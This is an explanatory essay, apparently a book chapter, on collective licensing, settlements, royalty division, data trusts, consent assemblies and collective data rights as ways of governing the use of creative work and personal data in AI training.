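Music societies have moved faster. In September 2024 GEMA, the German society that later won its case against OpenAI over song lyrics, proposed a licence that would take 30% of the net income an AI company earns from generating music. Composers would also get a share when somebody later uses the generated music, for instance in a film. A year later the Swedish society Stim began licensing songs for AI training, with a start-up called Songfox as its first customer.

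A collecting society can sell a licence only if the customer would otherwise be breaking the law. British law has no exception for commercial training, which helps the CLA. But a developer can train in another country and offer the finished model in Britain, as the Getty case showed. A House of Lords committee urged the government in March 2026 to take a "licensing-first" approach and reject any opt-out system, according to DLA Piper (2026). Without a law requiring licences, the developers most likely to buy one are those that already care about permission.

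### Extended licences

Under extended collective licensing, the law allows a society that already represents a large part of its field to license everyone in that field, including non-members. The Nordic countries introduced the idea in the early 1960s so that broadcasters could play any record without first checking who owned it.

DPIIT lists the safeguards that the European Broadcasting Union considers necessary. Non-members must receive the same payment as members and be free to leave at any time. If the society cannot find an owner, it must keep searching and hold the money for a minimum number of years.

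An author who does not reserve their rights under the EU's text and data mining exception allows training for free. Authors who stay silent under an extended licence also allow the use, but they can claim payment. The heirs of the forum member who died in 2012 could therefore collect something without having to object in time.

Spain's culture ministry drafted a decree in late 2024 that would have allowed extended licences for AI training. It dropped the plan within about two months, after many authors protested. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the Indian proposal, cites an informal Spanish survey in which authors said they would rather not have their works licensed to AI developers at all. An informal survey probably attracted the angriest authors, but the draft's failure shows that their view influenced the ministry.

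Nordic societies already sell licences for AI uses. In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Viveca Still, a legal adviser in Finland's finance ministry, questions whether these licences comply with EU law. Still considers it clear that an AI company needs permission to include protected works in its output, and seems to find it equally clear that nobody needs permission for a use that a copyright exception covers. A society that licenses such a use may be charging customers for something they could do for free. The limits of the mining exception remain uncertain, so a customer may reasonably pay for peace of mind, but it's hard to call that paying for consent.

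The U.S. Copyright Office has suggested extended licensing as a fallback if voluntary licences fail. It prefers this to a compulsory licence, whose fixed rates are hard to undo.

### India's compulsory licence

Under a compulsory licence, the law gives permission and the owner receives a fee. India already has one for radio and television broadcasts. In December 2025 a committee set up by DPIIT proposed another for AI training:

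- Developers could train on any copyright work they had lawfully accessed. They could not get round a paywall, but no owner could withhold a work from training.
- A government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a percentage of the developer's worldwide revenue from the AI system. It would review the rate every three years, and courts could overturn it.
- Developers would pay nothing until they earned revenue. Those already earning money from trained models would have to pay too.
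- A single non-profit body would collect the money and pass it to one society for each type of work. The societies would pay any owner who registered works with them, member or not.

The committee rejected an opt-out system because small creators can rarely use or enforce one, so it would mainly help large companies. It also worried that mass refusals would leave models with narrow, biased data. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out.

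The committee's argument holds for Ana, who has little use for a right she cannot enforce. But the committee would abolish the right to refuse for everyone, even people whose refusals work.

The plan has since stalled. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that a follow-up paper due in February had not appeared. On 24 July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused an interim order against OpenAI in a case brought by the news agency ANI. The judge provisionally found that OpenAI's training was fair dealing, the Indian counterpart of fair use, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. He added that building a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from multiple sources.

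A single blanket licence would avoid that problem, so the judge's reasoning does not count against the committee's scheme. But it weakens the scheme politically, because developers who expect to train for free have no reason to support a royalty.

### Payment without permission

Under some laws, authors receive payment for copying they were never asked to permit. In 1965 West Germany began charging makers of tape recorders a levy, because nobody could police copying at home. Buyers paid slightly more for each machine, and collecting societies divided the money among rightholders. Several other European countries later adopted similar levies.

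The European Copyright Society, a group of independent legal scholars, wants something comparable for AI. Its *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025) argues that authors and performers should receive fair payment at every stage, from training to the sale of a model, even when a publisher or record company holds their rights and has signed the licence. The society admits that each person's share of a fee covering a huge number of works may be minimal or hard to determine, so it suggests considering collective payment schemes, contributions to cultural funds, or a residual right, which an author keeps after transferring the copyright.

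Since 2022, Belgian law has let authors and performers who have transferred their rights to a producer still claim payment directly from streaming services and content-sharing platforms. They must claim it through a collecting society, and they cannot sell or waive this right. Spotify, Streamz and subsidiaries of Google and Meta are among the companies that challenged the law.

In an opinion on the case dated 19 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar concluded that EU law in principle allows a country to separate the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it, as long as rightholders can still authorise the use for free (summarised in the CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). Szpunar also concluded that the country's law must prevent services from paying twice for the same use and must not stop them from obtaining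 one licence for several countries. The judges have yet to rule.

The same split would suit AI training, although Streamz does not concern AI. A novelist whose publisher licensed a book against the novelist's wishes would at least receive some of the money. The condition about free use is harder to apply to a flat royalty. If a company sold access to an image generator trained only on pictures that photographers had released for anyone to use for free, India's scheme would still charge it a percentage of its revenue, because the pictures are in copyright.

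| Model | Who decides | Who can leave | Who receives money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence (CLA, GEMA) | Owners, by joining; the society then agrees terms | Anyone | Members |
| Extended licence (Nordic model) | The society, for its whole field | Anyone who opts out | Members and any non-members the society can find |
| Compulsory licence (Indian proposal) | Parliament; a committee sets the price | Nobody | Owners who register their works |
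| Levy or remuneration right | Parliament creates the right to payment | Authors cannot give up the Belgian right, though Szpunar would let rightholders permit free use | Authors and performers, through a society |

### The Anthropic settlement

The largest group payment for AI training data so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Three authors sued on behalf of all copyright owners in the same position, so the $1.5 billion settlement binds all of them except those who opted out. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave it final approval on 20 July 2026.

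The settlement fund comes to about $3,100 for each of the 482,460 listed works, before lawyers' fees. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that owners claimed payment for 440,490 of them, or 91.3%. By some estimates, fewer than 10% of people typically claim in a class action. The money for unclaimed works goes to the owners who did claim, which raises the figure to about $3,400 per work before fees.

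*Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that the owners of only 1,802 works, under 0.4% of the list, validly opted out. The judge overruled all 53 objections to the settlement. Some objectors thought the sum was too small. *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (Currier, 2026) reports that another complained that the list counts each copyright registration as one work even if it covers several books.

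In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's actions up to 25 August 2025. They kept any claims over future training or Claude's output, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026), and the deal requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated datasets. An author who opted out kept the right to sue, but could not remove a book from a model already trained on it.

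The payment of roughly $3,000 per book settled claims over Anthropic's pirated library, after the court had already ruled that the training was fair use. Anthropic's main risk was statutory damages, which under American law start at $750 per infringed work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The sum therefore reflects what owners can get from a developer that has broken the law, and is a poor guide to what a lawful developer would pay for consent to training.

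The list also left out most of the seven million files that Anthropic had downloaded. Many were duplicates, and others were books that nobody had registered in time with the U.S. Copyright Office. A forum writer like Ana, who has registered nothing, would have been left out for the same reason as those books' authors.

### The Google Books settlement

In 2011 a court rejected a more ambitious deal, a $125 million settlement between Google and the authors and publishers who had sued it in 2005. Google had scanned more than 12 million library books, many still in copyright, and shown users short extracts. The settlement would have let Google sell access to entire out-of-print books unless their owners objected, and required it to pay them 63% of the revenue.

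About 6,800 people opted out, and Judge Denny Chin refused to approve the settlement. The lawsuit had been about scanning and extracts, but the settlement would have released Google from liability for selling whole books in the future. Copyright owners would have lost rights by staying silent, and many could not have been expected to speak up because nobody knew who they were. Google would also have gained an advantage over rivals who had not copied books without permission. Chin thought Congress should decide what happens to books without known owners, and suggested that an opt-in settlement would meet many of the objections.

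The two deals differ mainly in their effect on people who never replied. The Anthropic settlement closed their claims over past copying. Google's would have created an extended licence for future use by private agreement, with Google as the only licensee and no legislature involved.

Refusing such a bargain also has risks. Google won the lawsuit, and an appeals court confirmed in 2015 that its scanning was fair use, so the authors got neither control nor payment.

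### Dividing a billion dollars

Indian radio stations once had to share 2% of their advertising revenue with music owners. If India applied that rate to AI, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would owe $1 billion a year, and the collecting societies would have to decide who gets it.

**Equal shares.** If owners have registered 10 million works, each work earns $100. This method costs little to run, but the payments depend heavily on what counts as a work. If each of Ana's 500 posts counted, she would receive about $50,000, while a novelist with one book as long as all her posts combined would get $100. If all 2 billion documents in a web dataset counted instead, each would earn 50 cents, giving Ana $250 and the novelist 50 cents.

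Paying by length removes that anomaly. If the 10 million works average 10,000 tokens, the fund would pay one cent per token, and Ana and the novelist would each receive $1,000. But paying by length would also reward padding, and anyone could register a million words written by a chatbot. DPIIT suggests recording when each work was created, so that a text written after a model's training earns nothing from that model.

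**Usage.** A society can pay for a song each time a radio station plays it, but training has no equivalent. The program processes a famous novel and a forgotten one in much the same way. DPIIT therefore suggests that societies might use signs of a work's standing, such as website traffic, past licences and awards. In its example, high-value works share 60% of the money, medium-value works 30% and low-value works 10%. If 1% of the 10 million works were high-value and 9% medium-value, the payments per work would be $6,000, about $333 and about $11. These signs measure how well known a work is, which may have little to do with what a model learned from it.

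Usage is a better guide when a chatbot fetches pages to answer questions, because the company can count how often it used each article.

**Measured influence.** The fairest-sounding method would pay people according to how much their work improved the model. One way to define this is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, and note how much the model's value rises when each person arrives. Then average that rise over every possible order of arrival:

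Ana's share = average over all orders of [value once Ana has joined − value just before she joined]

Suppose Ana and two neighbours each wrote an account of the flood, and any one account is enough for the model to describe it. This ability is worth $90 to the developer. Deleting any single account changes nothing, so if the developer paid people for what their refusal would cost, all three would get $0. The Shapley method instead averages what each person adds across the six orders in which the three could arrive. Ana adds $90 in the two orders where she comes first and nothing in the other four, so her share is $180 ÷ 6, or $30. Her neighbours get the same, and the shares add up to $90.

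Paying contributors as a group answers the developer's claim that each contribution is worthless because none is essential. The reasoning resembles Parfit's argument about the thousand torturers, except that the contributors share a gain instead of blame.

Calculating it for a real model is another matter:

- The exact calculation needs the value of a model trained on every possible combination of contributors. With three people there are eight combinations. With only 20 publishers there are more than a million, each needing its own training run. Researchers use approximations instead.
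- One post's effect is tiny. Two training runs on identical data can differ by more than that, because the parameters start out random.
- Someone has to choose what "value" means. A test of grammar and a test of local history would give Ana very different shares.
- People can cheat. If Ana posts her account twice under different names, four accounts share the $90 and her two bring in $45.

DPIIT concluded that such estimates would be speculative and cause disputes, and recommended a flat rate. It cites legal scholars who found no attribution technique that had been shown to work on complex generative models. Stim's licence requires software that tries to trace generated songs to human ones. But a generated song may resemble one that was never in the training data, so resemblance alone cannot show that a work influenced the model.

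Difficulty in measuring influence does not justify paying nobody. When a model has learned a pattern from thousands of people, splitting the money equally or by the length of each work is defensible, because no contributor could show a better claim than the others. A songwriter whose song the model can reproduce does have a better claim, and should be paid for that song separately.

### What a group licence leaves out

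Collecting societies serve people who make a living from their work, and forum writers have none. The British licence will reach authors and publishers through their own organisations. India's scheme would let anybody register, but Ana would have to supply the details of 500 posts for a payment that might not cover her time. Developers would also struggle to identify her as the owner of her posts. In *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) points out that people post stories and photographs on message forums with no sign of who owns them.

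One reply is to spend such money collectively. The Indian committee would keep the shares of unorganised groups for three years, then put the money into a welfare fund for training, equipment and shared studios if they had not formed a society. This would suit struggling musicians better than Ana. Grants to libraries or local news sites would probably better reflect what forum writers have in common, but no society currently has a mandate from them to ask for such grants.

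Licence fees also burden small developers most, which is part of the case for opt-out systems. Mullin similarly argues that if a Californian bill required developers to list the registered works they trained on, large companies would hire compliance teams and small ones might not try. India's royalty avoids much of this problem, because at 2% a start-up earning $100,000 would owe $2,000, and only after it had earned the money. A large upfront fee would be a barrier, as would a society that used its monopoly to charge too much.

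Money also does not satisfy people who wanted to refuse. An illustrator who opposes the mechanisation of art may find a cheque for $100 insulting. Under India's scheme, that illustrator could not refuse even if every other illustrator in the country wanted to refuse too. A lone refusal would not change the model, but the illustrator may still claim a say over their own pictures. An extended licence that is easy to opt out of would respect that claim and still pay people who don't respond, with little effect on the model if few opt out. If a great many opt out, that is a reason to doubt that the licensing society represented them.

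None of these schemes gives a say to people who own nothing in the dataset. A society of narrators could license recordings for a synthetic Glasgow voice at a good price, while the call-centre workers whom the voice replaced had no part in the negotiations. The society's duty is to its rightholders, and it might even benefit from the product's success, since a royalty based on revenue grows as more companies buy the voice.

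## Data trusts, fiduciaries and consent assemblies

A collecting society can bargain because it can withhold a whole repertoire, but it works only for people who own something worth licensing. Other proposals would let people act together over data that few of them could sell, such as forum posts, health records or recordings of a language. These proposals all assume that a group can achieve what Ana cannot alone. That depends partly on how much worse a model gets when people withhold data.

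### What a mass refusal would cost

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The error measures how badly a model predicts the next token. No amount of data can bring the error below 1.69, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

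DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. For a model like that, the formula gives an error of 1.937, which means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 14.4%. The table shows what happens if people withhold a random share of the text, and its last column shows how much the developer would have to enlarge the model to restore the original error.

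| Text withheld | Error | Typical probability of the correct token | Enlargement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.937 | 14.42% | None |
| 1% | 1.937 | 14.41% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 1.942 | 14.35% | 19% |
| 50% | 1.972 | 13.92% | Nearly 5 times the size |

A refusal by 1% of contributors, who could number in the millions, achieves almost nothing. Losing even half the text raises the error by only 1.8%. Small differences in error can go with noticeable differences in ability, though, and offsetting the loss would take a model about five times the size, which is expensive. When Epoch AI refitted the curve behind that estimate in 2024, the increase in error came out nearer 1%. The developer could also reuse the remaining text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text.

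The formula assumes that the people who refuse are a random sample, but a small group can matter far more if it holds most of the data on one subject. Suppose one beekeepers' forum accounts for 200,000 of the 2 billion documents in a crawl, and those documents are 95% of everything online about a particular bee disease. If the forum refuses, the developer loses 0.01% of its data but 95% of its text about the disease. Nobody has shown that the same curve holds for a single subject, but if it did, the part of the error that depends on data would more than double for that disease. The three accounts of the flood are a smaller example, because a joint refusal would leave the model with none to learn from unless someone had copied them.

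In *Data Leverage* (2020), Nicholas Vincent and colleagues call this kind of pressure a "data strike". Strikers can delete their data, stop using a service, or keep using it with privacy tools that block collection. Hashtag campaigns have shown that strikes don't need much central organisation. Strike leaders could use curves like the one above to predict the effect. The paper also describes the tactics of feeding a company misleading data and giving good data to its competitors.

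*Data Leverage* points out that a data strike's success depends on whether regulators can make companies regularly retrain or delete their models. Strikers also bear losses that other people avoid. Someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with friends, while those who stay would benefit from any concession the strike won.

Some data strikes aim to change public opinion more than the model. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes people who withhold data to start a wider campaign against surveillance. Such a campaign could succeed with too few people to affect any model. But a strike only lets a group refuse, so a group that wants to agree to something on stated terms needs someone who can negotiate for it.

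### Trustees, companies and cooperatives

In a legal trust, one person holds property or rights for the benefit of others, and a court can remove a trustee who betrays them. Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, proposed in *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019) that people should pool their data protection rights in such trusts. People would join a trust whose aims they shared, and its trustees would exercise members' rights to see, move and erase their data. One trust might favour medical research, another might refuse all commercial use, and members could switch between them.

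With a data trust, Ana would not have to write to every developer herself, because her trustees could object for 100,000 members at once and negotiate with the developer over what would satisfy them. But the trustees would have only the rights she gave them, with the same limits. If the GDPR lets her object only on grounds relating to her own situation, her trustees would have to find such grounds for each member.

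In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin, a legal scholar at Yale, argues that online companies that collect people's data should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He compares these companies with doctors and lawyers, who know a great deal about the people they serve and may not use that knowledge against them.

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by David Pozen and Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, criticizes the idea that platforms should owe fiduciary duties to their users. Khan and Pozen argued that these duties would conflict with the ones company directors already owe to shareholders, who profit when users spend more time on a platform and disclose more. A doctor's income, by contrast, doesn't normally depend on keeping patients unwell. They also feared that the idea would distract lawmakers from the market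 power of the largest platforms. Balkin replied that companies must already obey many laws that reduce their profits, and that a duty to users would be another.

The reply addresses the conflict of duties but not the problem of incentives, because a court would have to enforce loyalty in a business that earns money from disloyalty. The proposal also fits AI training badly, because Balkin's argument starts from the trust that users place in a company. Ana may use a chatbot, but as a contributor of training data she usually has no relationship with its developer.

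In a data cooperative, the members control the organisation, usually with one vote each. The Swiss cooperative MIDATA, founded in 2015, stores people's health data. Its members vote on how it runs, but each person decides, study by study, whether researchers may use their own data.

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates intermediaries of this kind. They must register, may not use the data for their own purposes, and must keep the service legally separate from their other businesses. Those that serve individuals must act in those individuals' best interests.

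| Arrangement | Who decides | Duty | For whom | How a person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up data trust | Trustees | Undivided loyalty, enforced by courts | People who placed their rights in the trust | Withdraws the rights or moves to another trust |
| Information fiduciary | The company | Care, confidentiality, loyalty | The company's users | Stops using the service |
| Data cooperative | Members and the board they elect | The cooperative's own rules | Members | Resigns and takes the data out |
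| EU data intermediary | Each person or company sharing data | Neutrality, plus individuals' best interests | Customers | Withdraws permission |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of the Digital Omnibus, would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a simplified version of its rules into another law. Registration would become voluntary. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from the member states dated 29 May, says the present rules are too strict for intermediaries "to find a sustainable financial model". It would let an intermediary run its data-sharing service and its other businesses in the same company, as long as it kept their functions apart. The draft also drops a planned European consent form for people who donate data to public causes.

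The digital rights group EDRi objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that voluntary registration could leave the official trust label with little meaning. The European Parliament may take a different approach, since a draft report from two of its committees contains new rules on intermediaries, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The label is worth little if intermediaries don't have to earn it, but strict rules do little for contributors if hardly any intermediary can stay in business under them.

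None of the four arrangements represents Ben, whom the police detain because other people shared pictures of the same tattoo he has. The trust could make things worse for him. If Adam and other tattoo enthusiasts form one and want to help the police, the trustees must pursue that aim because they owe the members undivided loyalty.

### Three attempts

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran three pilots with government support in 2018 and 2019. One explored sharing images and sounds to detect the illegal wildlife trade, one explored sharing food waste figures, and one looked at parking and heating data in the London borough of Greenwich. The institute used "data trust" loosely, for any legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data. Its lawyers advised against using trust law, partly because English law does not clearly treat data as property that a trustee can hold.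 Delacroix and Lawrence avoid this problem by placing rights, rather than data, in the trust. The pilots found organisations interested in sharing their data, but did not test whether thousands of individuals would pool their rights and stay together in a dispute with a large company.

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a waterfront district in Toronto where sensors would have recorded traffic, energy use and people's movements in public places, including those of people just passing through. In 2018 the company proposed that an independent trust approve and supervise this data collection.

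Sidewalk Labs' proposed data trust addressed a gap in individual consent, because pedestrians cannot sign a consent form for every sensor on the street. But the company wanted to build the district and had also designed the body that would supervise it. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser in October 2018 because the plan did not guarantee that everyone collecting data would remove identifying details at the source. A year later Sidewalk Labs dropped the trust and accepted that public bodies would lead on data governance. It abandoned the project in May 2020, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

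In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to read phrases aloud for a speech recognition system. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours. Te Hiku chose not to make the recordings freely available, reasoning that open data mostly benefits those who already have the money and engineers to exploit it.

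Te Hiku's licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings without claiming to own them, and grants access to organisations that respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and return the benefits to Māori people. Its duty comes from custom as well as contract, and is owed to a community that includes people who recorded nothing. Nobody can resign from a language community the way a member can resign from a cooperative.

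Like the beekeepers' forum in the earlier example, Te Hiku held a large share of the good data on one subject, but it could not control everything a developer might learn. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, on data that included 1,381 hours of Māori speech gathered from the internet. Te Hiku's refusal protected its own high-quality recordings, but not the language as a whole.

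The case is encouraging partly because speakers of te reo Māori were already a group, with institutions, a shared history and reasons to trust a local broadcaster. The people who posted on public forums between 2005 and 2020 have none of these.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

Lin Kyi, Paul Gölz, Robin Berjon and Asia Biega propose in *From Clicks to Consensus* to create a representative group where none exists. Their consent assembly follows the model of citizens' assemblies, such as the Irish ones on abortion and same-sex marriage:

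1. A regulator or company makes a written request that sets out the planned use of data, the reasons for it and its likely effects. A data protection authority could organise the assembly.
2. The organisers invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. From those who accept, a lottery picks between 30 and 200 members who match the population in age, gender and other respects, perhaps including their attitudes to privacy.
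3. Companies, lawyers, engineers and campaigners explain the plan, and members question them.
4. Members discuss it in small groups and together, with a neutral facilitator, and can negotiate with the organisations that want the data.
5. The assembly accepts the plan, rejects it or accepts it on conditions, such as a limit on how long a company may keep the data. A new panel meets when the technology or the law changes.

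Assemblies would decide on each purpose rather than each company, because holding one for every company would be impractical. Some of the usual objections to individual consent would disappear, since members would have time to understand the plan and nobody else would have to read anything. Members could also refuse an open-ended purpose, whereas the committee that supervises a biobank under broad consent may have no mandate to do so.

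The paper gives a hypothetical example of how this would work for the start-up that wants to buy users' pictures from online platforms to train an image generator. The data protection authority surveys several thousand people, then invites some who have uploaded pictures and some who haven't, because the pictures also show people without accounts. It holds a second assembly of women and racialised people, who have often fared badly under earlier AI systems. The start-up and the platforms present their case, and independent experts answer questions. The assembly refuses because its members conclude that people who agreed to "sharing data with third parties" years ago could not have foreseen this use. The start-up may try again with pictures uploaded since people learned what generative AI does.

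Kyi and colleagues invented the refusal and the rest of the story. They used speculative design, which means describing a possible future in enough detail to examine it. An outside expert on citizens' assemblies reviewed the story for realism, but nobody has tried a consent assembly, and the example is not evidence of what a real one would decide.

The paper cites some evidence from ordinary citizens' assemblies. In one study, 90% of the proposals that members put forward had the support of more than 70% of them. Other research found that members can see through attempts by powerful organisations to steer them, but this may not hold for decisions about training data, where companies would have far more money at stake than most of those organisations did.

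Kyi and colleagues suggest that an assembly should pass on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support, but this rule needs more work. If 80% of the population would favour a plan after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 100 would still fall short of 75% about one time in eleven, and a panel of 30 about one time in four. If 60% of a panel accepts the plan and 40% rejects it, neither side reaches the threshold, so the existing rule stays in force. The developer could then go ahead if that rule is opt-out, but not if it is opt-in.

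The law is another obstacle, because the GDPR requires consent to be specific to the person and purpose. The paper accepts that a collective decision may not meet this requirement. It suggests, among other options, that assemblies set a default that individuals could change. That would work within existing law, but the assembly would then decide only what happens to people who make no choice, and individuals would still consent or object for themselves.

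### Two water suppliers

Viljoen argues that consent is the wrong test for many collective decisions about data. She compares two imaginary organisations that collect the same data on household water use: Watercorp, a private company that wants the data for profit, and Waterorg, a public body that wants it to manage a shared water supply.

A theory based on individual control has trouble distinguishing Watercorp from Waterorg. Under that theory, Watercorp does nothing wrong if every household clicks to give valid consent, while Waterorg wrongs any household that it measures against its will. Yet in a drought, Waterorg has a good reason to measure everybody, because the households that use the most water have the most reason to refuse. If a tenth of households use half the water and all of them opt out, Waterorg has no data on half of the water use.

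Paying households for their data, or giving them stronger personal rights over it, would have the same weakness. Viljoen would instead ask whether collecting the data serves equality and whether the people it affects have a real say in it through public institutions.

The comparison is persuasive about water, but it assumes the public body has a good purpose. A public body might also pass the readings to the immigration police. The FBI's tattoo recognition project was public too, and Ben had no more say in it than he would have had in a private one. Public ownership helps only if people can find out what the organisation is doing and stop it.

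The law already makes some decisions this way. Americans must answer the census, and officials who disclose an individual's answers commit a crime. The justification for the census does not depend on each household's consent.

### When someone in the group refuses

Suppose 80% of an assembly votes to allow training on forum posts, but Ana has already said no. Whether the assembly can consent for her depends on where its authority comes from.

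In delegated consent, a person authorises someone else to decide for them. Data trusts work this way, as do collecting societies that authors join voluntarily. A trustee can consent for Ana because she granted that power, and can do so only until she withdraws it. Nobody can delegate consent for a person who has refused to take part. An assembly whose members Ana did not choose has no power to consent for her, however closely they resemble her.

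Democratic authority binds people who disagree, so a driver who voted against a speed limit still has to obey it. Some philosophers have argued that people consent to this authority by staying in the country. David Hume answered in 1748 that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea. Many people whose data is online are in a similar position, since they cannot easily leave the internet.

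The better justification is that when people disagree about a matter that needs a single decision for everyone, giving each person an equal say is a fair way to settle it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority decisions on roughly these grounds in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). The argument applies only to matters that people cannot settle separately, and it does not justify a majority taking whatever it likes from a minority.

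By that standard, an assembly has little reason to override Ana's refusal. A developer can leave out her 500 posts with almost no loss, so her neighbours can still have their model. Kyi and colleagues would let people opt out of an assembly's decisions, which seems right for her posts.

But a right to opt out works less well when the assembly has refused. Suppose it rejects TattooView AI's plan, and Adam still wants to upload his pictures. If he and enough other enthusiasts are allowed to opt out of the refusal and do so, the police will still detain Ben. Protecting Ben therefore requires the authority to overrule people like Adam, who are willing to share facts about themselves, and no form of delegated consent can provide that authority.

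The authority to make an assembly's refusal binding has to come from a more accountable body than one chosen by lottery. Voters can't remove an assembly's members, and most people never hear about the invitation to join. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee reviews a citizens' assembly's recommendations, and the government has to give reasons for declining any of them. A binding refusal would need to go through a legislature in a similar way. It would also apply only in that country, while a developer trains on posts from many countries.

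The assembly comes closest of these proposals to including Ben, because it invites people whose data isn't in use. Random selection may still miss him. If one person in a thousand has a tattoo that the police associate with a gang, a panel of 100 has about a 90% chance of including no one with such a tattoo. The separate assemblies for groups at particular risk would help only if the organisers knew in advance that tattooed people were such a group.

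Other rights could protect people affected by a system that does not use their data, without requiring anyone's consent. For *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, Tennison (2024) commissioned lawyers to examine what British law offers these people. In one scenario, a police force uses old crime records to decide where to send patrols, so officers stop and search more people in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. The review found gaps in legal protection before, during and after the use of such systems.

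Tennison recommends that organisations assess how their systems affect communities, consult the people affected and publish more about how the systems work. Groups should also be able to claim redress together, because a harm may be too small for one person to sue over, or that person may struggle to recognise it as part of a pattern. For example, when navigation apps send drivers down residential streets as shortcuts, each car adds little noise, the congestion data identifies nobody, and the residents may not use the apps themselves.

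Under these rights, the company would have to hear from people with Ben's tattoo before selling its tool to the police, and if officers kept detaining the wrong people, those people could challenge it together. Ben would not have a veto over TattooView AI, and he might lose the argument.
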